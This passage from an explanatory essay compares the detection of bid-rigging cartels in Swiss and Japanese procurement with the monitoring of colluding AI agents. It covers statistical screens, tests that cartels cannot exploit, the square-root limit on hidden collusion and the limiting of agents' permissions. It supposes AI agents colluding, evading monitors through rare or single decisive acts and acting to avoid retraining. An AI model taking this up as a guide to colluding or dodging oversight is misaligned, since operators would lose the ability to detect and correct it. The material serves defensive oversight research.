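All 103 pairs were colluding, but only two failed the independence test after correction. (At the usual 5% level, about five of 103 honest pairs would fail by chance before correction.) The exchangeability test flagged a larger share of pairs after the cartel had ended than while it was running. That comparison is rough because the later period contains few tenders, but an authority could not have used the results to tell the two periods apart.

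The low number of failing pairs could be due to small samples as well as successful imitation. Many pairs had met in only about 20 tenders, and a correlation from that few has to be stronger than about 0.44 in either direction to be significant. The regression also adjusts for each tender's average, which produces a correlation of roughly −0.2 between bidders when about six bid independently. Of the 17 failures before correction, 16 were negative correlations, so some may be due more to this adjustment than to collusion.

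The firms in the Ticino cartel copied the relation between bids and costs found in honest bidding, but their bids were much too close to one another. The coefficient of variation averaged 0.03 during the cartel and 0.098 afterwards. Imhof, Madies and Huber think that simple screens based on such statistics would probably have exposed the cartel, though this judgement benefits from hindsight, because Ticino helped to set the thresholds used in See-Gaster. The case still supports their advice to use several methods together.

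### A baseline that the cartel had shaped

Customers paid much more while the cartel operated. In a regression that controlled for costs, the season and a time trend, bids were 45% higher during the cartel than after it, and winning bids were 56% higher. More flexible machine-learning estimates put winning bids between 56% and 92% higher. The 45% figure is the lowest of the central estimates, and its margin of error runs from near zero to over 100%. Prices may also be unusually low in the first year after a cartel if its former members fight for business, which would inflate these estimates. Even so, the commission itself estimated an increase of more than 30%, according to Wallimann and colleagues.

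Officials could already check bids against the canton engineers' estimates of what each contract should cost. During the cartel, bids were close to or above those estimates. After March 2005, the lowest bids fell to about 30% below them. On a job estimated at 100 francs, a cartel bid of 100 would have been about 43% higher than the competitive bid of 70.

The engineers had probably based their estimates on bids from previous years. Once those bids came from the cartel, the estimates reflected the cartel's own prices, and an outcome monitor that compared new bids with the estimates would have found nothing wrong. The bound on hidden harm offers no protection here, because the officials were not comparing the bids with an honest baseline.

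Bajari and Ye's study also used engineers' estimates as a benchmark, since they were supposed to represent a fair market value. Winning bids averaged 100.3% of the estimates. That could mean that the engineers understood a competitive market well, but in Ticino a similar match was a by-product of collusion, so the ratio alone is not enough to tell competition from collusion.

Imhof, Madies and Huber recommend independent cost estimates and comparisons with other regions, but collusion can distort both. An engineer in Ticino who added up the cost of materials would still have needed a price for asphalt, which came mostly from plants that cartel members controlled. Prices from other cantons might not have been free of collusion either, since the commission later sanctioned road builders in Aargau, Zurich, See-Gaster and Graubünden. The overseer has to check whether the suspects could have influenced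 any part of a baseline.

### Cartels that nobody found

All the accuracy figures above come from discovered cartels. Wachs and Kertész cite research that puts the chance of discovery at about 10% a year. At that rate, slightly more than half of cartels that ran for six years would go undiscovered. If careless cartels are easier to catch, screens trained on discovered cartels will look more accurate than they are, and will be worst at recognising careful cartels.

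The examples of honest bidding have problems too. Fazekas and colleagues take theirs from the same markets after the authorities broke up each cartel. The product and many of the firms are the same, but the firms know they have attracted attention, and some may go on avoiding competition without any agreement. Other things also change over time, so a screen that separates the two periods perfectly may have learned partly to tell early contracts from late ones.

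Researchers can avoid learning only from cartels that were caught by searching a market with no known cartels, but then they have nothing to check their results against. Wachs and Kertész searched nearly 150,000 public contracts in Georgia for groups of firms that often bid against one another and rarely against anyone else. When only members of such a group bid, contracts cost an average of 93.8% of the buyer's maximum price, compared with 91.4% for other groups. Members were also about half as likely to lodge a legal protest when another member won. Both findings fit collusion, but Georgia's competition authority had never confirmed a cartel in public procurement, so it isn't known how many of these groups colluded. In the See-Gaster case, a screen did find an unreported cartel, but one success doesn't indicate how many others the screen missed.

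### From road builders to AI agents

An overseer of AI agents could use the See-Gaster method with few changes. A weak sign of collusion in one auction or code review doesn't justify action, but the overseer can check whether such signs keep involving the same agents. Agents may also provide far more cases to check than road builders do. Ticino had about 30 public tenders a year, and a busy trading agent might make that many decisions in an hour.

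The Ticino strategy would also work for agents. Two haulage agents could give every contract to whichever firm had the nearest spare lorry and still charge far too much. They would look honest to a monitor that checked only who won or whether bids followed costs. The agent that controlled supplies in the hospital experiment is comparable to the asphalt plants.

The variance screen is less likely to work on language-model agents. It relies on human habits, such as trying not to look expensive, that these agents may not share. An agent could draw its cover bids from a realistic spread with almost no extra effort, whether or not it knew about the screen. The independence test could instead flag honest pairs, because of the shared errors described earlier.

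Proving suspected collusion would also work differently with AI agents. The Swiss commission could search offices, and cartel members could confess in return for leniency. Agents with a secret key might leave no written agreement to find, and an offer of leniency may not lead them to confess. But a company that runs its own agents can inspect their memories.

The operator can also get honest bids for comparison without waiting for a cartel to collapse, by giving randomly chosen contracts to fresh, isolated copies of its agents. If prices on those contracts fell by 30%, the operator would have the kind of evidence that engineers in Ticino got only after the cartel there ended in March 2005. Unchanged prices would be weaker evidence that the agents had been bidding honestly, since the copies would keep any habit of colluding that they learned in training.

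## Colluders who know the test, act rarely or act once

The road builders in Ticino prepared their cover bids to withstand an official's questions, but they could not know which statistics economists would later calculate. AI agents may know the tests in advance, because papers about screens are public and language models train on public text. Colluders who know a test can adjust their behaviour to pass it. Some tests also carry a penalty that colluders can use to hold their own group together.

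### A test that strengthens a cartel

*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a sensible-looking test that creates a cartel. Two firms bid for a series of contracts. The work costs them nothing, the buyer will pay at most 1, and the lowest bid wins, with ties broken at random. Suppose each firm has a discount factor of 0.4, so it values income from the next contract at 0.4 times the same income now.

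If both firms always bid 1, each earns an average of 0.5 per contract. A firm that bids slightly less wins the current contract for nearly 1, but its rival then retaliates and the price falls to zero for good. Multiplying this single payment by one minus the discount factor makes it comparable to a steady income, and here gives nearly 0.6. This is more than the 0.5 from colluding, so the cartel cannot last and the price stays at zero, the competitive level.

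Now suppose a regulator fines both firms if the winning bid suddenly moves to a new level. Such screens are common because prices often jump when a cartel forms or collapses. The regulator checks after three contracts, ignores changes of up to 0.1, and fines each firm 1.5. The firms can now safely bid 1, then 1, then 0.9. If either undercuts the other, the price changes by more than 0.1 and both pay the fine. The table compares a firm's gain from undercutting with the cost of its fine, both valued at the moment it undercuts.

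| Contract on which a firm undercuts | Gain from undercutting | Cost of the fine |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Second | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.45 | 1.50 |

The cartel was too weak to punish a member that undercut the others, but the regulator now does so instead. Undercutting is therefore never profitable, and the buyer spends 2.9 on three contracts that would have cost nothing without the regulator. The size of the fine is invented, but Ortner and colleagues prove that a large enough fine always has this effect in their model.

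An overseer of AI agents could make the same mistake by retraining every agent in a market whenever prices move sharply. An agent that stands to lose from retraining would then have a reason to leave high prices unchanged.

### Tests that an honest firm can always pass

Ortner and colleagues recommend safe tests. Given enough data, a firm is almost certain to pass a safe test if it makes its most profitable bid in each auction taken on its own. This must hold whatever the other firms do, and for every pattern of costs and information that the regulator considers possible.

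A cartel cannot use a safe test to threaten its members, because a member that leaves can bid honestly and expect to pass. In the example above, the firm that undercut its rival failed the test because the rival retaliated, which the firm could not control. Ortner and colleagues prove that, as the record grows, safe tests enable no collusion that was not already possible. These tests also do almost no harm to honest firms. The table gives the researchers' assessment of several familiar screens.

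| What the screen looks for | Is it safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden change in price | No | A price war among other firms can make an honest firm fail |
| Bids that costs do not explain and that move together | Yes, if honest firms' costs are independent once the recorded factors are allowed for | A firm that bids alone has no way to match the others |
| Firms that respond differently to the same costs | No | An honest firm bids differently when its rivals are a cartel |
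| Firms that win less often after recent wins | No | A cartel can arrange its bids so that an outsider shows this pattern |
| The same pattern, among narrow winners and narrow losers only | Yes | For an honest firm, chance decides which side of a narrow margin it falls on |
| Tenders with tightly clustered bids | Probably not | The result depends on everyone in the tender |

A regulator can still use an unsafe screen as a first step. If it acts only against firms that also fail a safe test, the combination is safe. An unsafe test can also be harmless if a firm leaving the cartel can always find some way to pass it without losing money.

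Counting joint approvals, as in the two-reviewer example, is not safe because it can implicate an honest reviewer. An honest reviewer approves 10% of bad changes by mistake. If its partner approved everything, the pair would jointly approve 10% of bad changes, which is ten times the honest baseline. An overseer who responded by retraining both would punish the honest reviewer too. Testing whether the two reviewers' decisions are correlated avoids this problem, as long as neither sees the other's decision first and the overseer has accounted for their shared blind spots.

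Safe tests can sometimes end collusion. One flags a firm that ties or loses by a tiny margin too often. Preparing a bid costs money, so an honest firm bids only if it expects to earn that money back. It would not keep losing narrowly, because a slightly lower bid would win many of those contracts at little cost. If a bid costs at least 3% of the maximum price to prepare, an honest firm should tie or lose by less than 0.3% in at most a tenth of auctions.

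Two colluding firms would earn most by both bidding the maximum, but then they would tie every time and fail the test. To pass, they have to lower the winning bid in many auctions, which makes colluding less valuable. Firms that were only just patient enough to collude would then gain more by undercutting each other. Because they know the cartel will collapse once the regulator starts watching, they have no reason to cooperate before then either. This result covers only discount factors slightly above the minimum needed for collusion, about 0.52 with these bidding costs. More patient firms might be able to keep colluding and still pass.

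Ortner and colleagues also prove that any cartel that survives a safe test adapts until it passes with high probability. If a test never raises an alarm, the overseer therefore cannot conclude that nobody is colluding, although the test may still be reducing the harm.

### Bids that are never close

Japanese public works contracts provide some evidence that real cartels adapt. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2018), in *Data Driven Regulation*, examined about 90,000 auctions that a national ministry held between 2001 and 2006, with a median of ten bidders. They measured how far each bid was above or below the lowest competing bid. Very few bids won or lost by a small margin, and the same was true of about 1,500 auctions in the city of Tsuchiura.

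No competitive firm would bid this way, whatever it knew about its rivals. If the next bid is almost never within 1% of the winner's, the winner could raise its bid by nearly 1% and win just as often. A competitive firm would keep raising its bids until a further 1% increase lost it at least 1% of its contracts. The gap almost disappeared among bids below 80% of the maximum price, so the habit of bidding in round numbers doesn't explain it.

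Four groups of firms in the national data later came under investigation for collusion. For makers of traffic signs, bridge structures and floodgates, the gap disappeared after the investigation began. It remained for suppliers of prestressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and, according to court documents, continued to collude for some time.

The gap is thus good evidence of collusion, but weaker evidence that the colluders were responding to a screen. Ortner and colleagues suggest that the cartels kept their bids apart because regulators often treat close bids as suspicious. In Tsuchiura, winning bids also tended to stay clear of the maximum price, which fits that explanation. But Ortner and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, and say the gap could also come from using a go-between to coordinate bids. Swiss cartels, as described earlier, left a similar gap for a different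 reason, to make sure that the buyer chose the firm they had picked to win.

Whatever its cause, the gap is the basis of a safe test. A cartel that avoids close bids to pass one test can fail the other, so using both gives it fewer ways to avoid detection.

Adapting to evade detection can also make misconduct less effective. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wang and Wellman of spoofing, which misleads other traders about demand. Simulated spoofers could adapt to a series of improved detectors, but their manipulation worked less well as a result. An overseer should therefore measure how much harm adapted colluders can still do, as well as how often they escape detection.

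*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar experiment for AI agents in simulated procurement auctions, peer review and code review. The colluders would know how the detector works but would not have the honest records used to set its threshold. They would adapt to the detector over several rounds, and the experiment would track how much they could still communicate and how often they were caught. The paper includes tables of results but describes the numbers in them as illustrative placeholders, so they provide no evidence about how well any detector copes with adaptation.

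### How much rare collusion can stay hidden

Colluders who cannot make each act look honest can act less often. As before, let $P$ be the distribution of honest records and $Q$ that of colluding ones. If they collude in a randomly chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, the distribution becomes $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the average evidence per case is approximately

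$$D\bigl((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q \,\|\, P\bigr) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\chi^2, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{(Q(x)-P(x))^2}{P(x)}$$

*Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (Bloch, 2015) proves precise versions of this formula. The formula has no term proportional to $\varepsilon$ because collusion makes some records more likely and others less likely by the same total amount, and these changes cancel to first order. Halving the collusion rate therefore cuts the evidence per case to a quarter.

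Suppose the colluders want to keep the total evidence over $n$ cases below some budget $b$. Since the total is $n\varepsilon^2\chi^2/2$, the number of cases in which they can collude is at most

$$n\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2bn}{\chi^2}}$$

A hundred times as many cases thus allows only ten times as many hidden acts. For the two reviewers, let $Q$ be the behaviour that raises joint approvals of bad changes from 1% to 5%, which gives $\chi^2 \approx 0.198$. With a budget of 0.1 nats, they can use it in about 100 of 10,000 cases. Each use adds 0.04 joint approvals on average, or about four in total.

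| Bad changes reviewed | Joint approvals by an honest pair | Typical random variation | Extra joint approvals within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | ±10 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | ±100 | 40 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | ±1,000 | 400 |

The extra approvals stay hidden because they are fewer than the typical variation in an honest pair's total. A general inequality, which Ghanem also uses, implies that any test that flags 5% of honest pairs can catch at most 27% of colluding pairs that keep within a budget of 0.1 nats. In this example, the best such test would catch only about 12%.

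So the overseer cannot rule out a small amount of collusion, but colluders have to become steadily more cautious as the record grows. If they keep colluding at a constant rate, however low, the overseer will eventually have enough evidence to detect them. Ghanem's proposal describes a rate of hidden communication below which detection is infeasible. That rate falls as the overseer collects more records, unless the colluders imitate honest behaviour exactly.

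Radio engineers know this result as the square-root law. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender who transmits a faint signal to a receiver while a warden listens for it. The receiver and the warden both hear the signal mixed with random noise. If the sender and receiver share a secret, the sender can reliably transmit a number of hidden bits proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ uses of the channel. If the number of bits grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, either the warden becomes almost certain to detect the transmission as $n$ grows or the receiver can't reliably read the message.

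A similar law holds for hiding a message by altering an existing picture or file. The number of elements the sender can safely alter grows with the square root of the file's size. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) attributes the resemblance to the mathematics of statistical testing. In both settings, hiding something changes the distribution the warden observes. Perfectly secure steganography leaves that distribution unchanged, so the square-root limit does not apply to it. Harmful actions are more like the radio signal, provided the overseer's record captures the harm.

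Bloch sets out two exceptions, both relevant to agents. Colluders cannot hide even a slowly growing number of acts if each leaves a trace that honest behaviour never produces. If the acts look exactly like honest behaviour, the number that stays hidden can grow in proportion to the number of cases. The second exception covers the reviewers described earlier, who let through dangerous changes, as long as the overseer records only their decisions.

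The limit also assumes that the overseer knows the honest rate of joint approval exactly. If the overseer knows it only to within 0.1 percentage points, a pair could add up to 1,000 joint approvals in a million cases, rather than 40, without clearly exceeding the honest rate. More records of the suspected pair would not reduce that uncertainty. Bloch notes that earlier research on radio had also found ways to exceed the square-root law's limit when the warden doesn't know the noise exactly.

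An overseer who monitors agents continuously doesn't know when collusion might begin. A standard method, CuSum, keeps a running score of the evidence, resets it to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. Against the bold pair, who jointly approve 5% of bad changes, the overseer can make false alarms a hundred times rarer by accepting a delay of only about 73 more cases.

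*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an adversary that knows how often the overseer accepts a false alarm and chooses its behaviour accordingly. The average delay before detection can then grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, whereas against a fixed adversary it grows only with the logarithm of that time. Suppose honest reviewers would trigger a false alarm once every 10,000 bad changes on average, and colluders add four joint approvals per 10,000. By the formulas the paper studies, the first alarm would come after about 7,600 bad changes and would be hard to tell from an ordinary false alarm.

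An overseer who dismisses that alarm and resets the score to zero also gives the colluders a new allowance of extra approvals. At four extra approvals in every 10,000 cases, they would make 400 over a million cases, ten times as many as the table allows. The overseer should therefore keep the old records and test the whole history from time to time.

### One decisive act

A limit of 40 hidden acts in a million is reassuring if each does little harm, but not if a single act can do serious harm. Suppose two reviewers judge 10,000 changes honestly and then both approve one that gives an attacker control of the company's payments. Until then, their record has exactly the same distribution as an honest pair's, so even a very long record leaves the odds of collusion unchanged. Testing what their messages let them do may not help either, because they could store the hidden content until they need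 it.

The evidence after the act may also be weak. A joint approval is five times as likely from the bold pair as from an honest pair, so if the odds of collusion were 1 to 1,000 before the approval, they are 1 to 200 after it. A serious fault may strengthen the case, but honest reviewers sometimes miss serious faults too. Even conclusive evidence would come after the attacker had access.

The earlier bound on hidden harm still holds, but it guarantees little when $B$, the most harm one case can do, is very large. If one approval could cause a loss of \$1 billion, colluders could add \$1,000 to the average loss per case while differing from honest agents by only one part in a million.

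Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that it matters whether an attack can be undone as well as whether it can be detected. An operator can reverse a mistaken bank transfer or restore a system from a backup. The operator can also cancel a leaked password, but cannot take back what a thief has already copied. They also warn that an attack is much harder to defend against if it is hard to detect, unfolds over a long time and does permanent damage. Each of these properties weakens a different defence.

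Detecting collusion after a single act still has some value, because the operator can check other copies of the agents for the same weakness and remove any that have it before they act. The prospect of later punishment also deters some firms from forming cartels, but it is less clear that it would deter an agent that does not expect to need its position afterwards.

### Limiting harm in advance

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that operators of high-stakes systems should not rely on detection alone. They recommend restricting agents' communication, permissions, resources and shared data so that even undetected colluders can do only limited harm. These restrictions reduce $B$ in the bound, whether or not the overseer has a good honest baseline. If each of the 40 hidden approvals could cost \$100,000, the total could reach \$4 million. A cap of \$1,000 per case would reduce that maximum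 to \$40,000.

An operator can limit what agents do without knowing which of them are colluding, and the limits can be strictest where harm is permanent. It can require a person to approve any irreversible action and bar agents from taking certain actions alone. It can also divide its network so that a compromised group of agents cannot reach everything, cut connections between agents during risky operations, and keep a way to shut agents down.

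Limits on individual agents or actions are not enough. Ten colluding agents that may each spend \$10,000 can together spend \$100,000 unless the operator also limits the total. Separately permitted actions can also combine to cause harm. If one agent may read customer records and another may send files outside the company, together they can leak the records. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that designing permission systems to judge whole sequences of actions is an open research problem.

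Restrictions also apply to honest agents, which are usually the large majority. An alarm interrupts only the agents it flags, but a spending cap or a wait for human approval slows every agent. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term "multi-agent security tax" for the losses of efficiency and performance researchers have observed when tightening controls on groups of agents.

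Rewording agents' messages to remove hidden content can make the agents much worse at their task. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report an experiment in which agents built simple computer games together while another program reworded their messages. Without rewording, the agents succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts and failed in 16, with partial success in the rest. Simple rewording cut the successes to four and raised the failures to 30. Context-aware rewording did no better, with three successes and 33 failures. Some ways of hiding messages still remained.

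Other restrictions interfere much less with agents' work. CaMeL, a system for protecting agents from malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages, divides each task between two language models. One plans it using only the user's request, and the other reads untrusted material but cannot use any tools. A separate program checks every action against security rules before allowing it. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, this stopped nearly all such attacks in a standard test while agents completed about as many tasks as before. It works less well when the plan has to depend on the untrusted material. CaMeL also addresses outsiders' instructions rather than collusion, so agents may complete fewer tasks under restrictions meant to limit collusion.

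An operator can reduce the work by applying strict controls only to the few actions that could do severe or permanent harm. If 1% of code changes fall in this group, people would have to review 100 of every 10,000. But colluding agents must not decide which changes belong in the group, and human reviewers need to inspect the actual changes rather than rely on the agents' summaries.

Strict limits can also make collusion easier to detect. If honest agents never try to exceed a limit, a single blocked attempt is strong evidence against the agent that made it, and the overseer gets this evidence before any harm occurs. In practice, honest agents may sometimes try forbidden actions by mistake, so the overseer would first have to measure how often they do.
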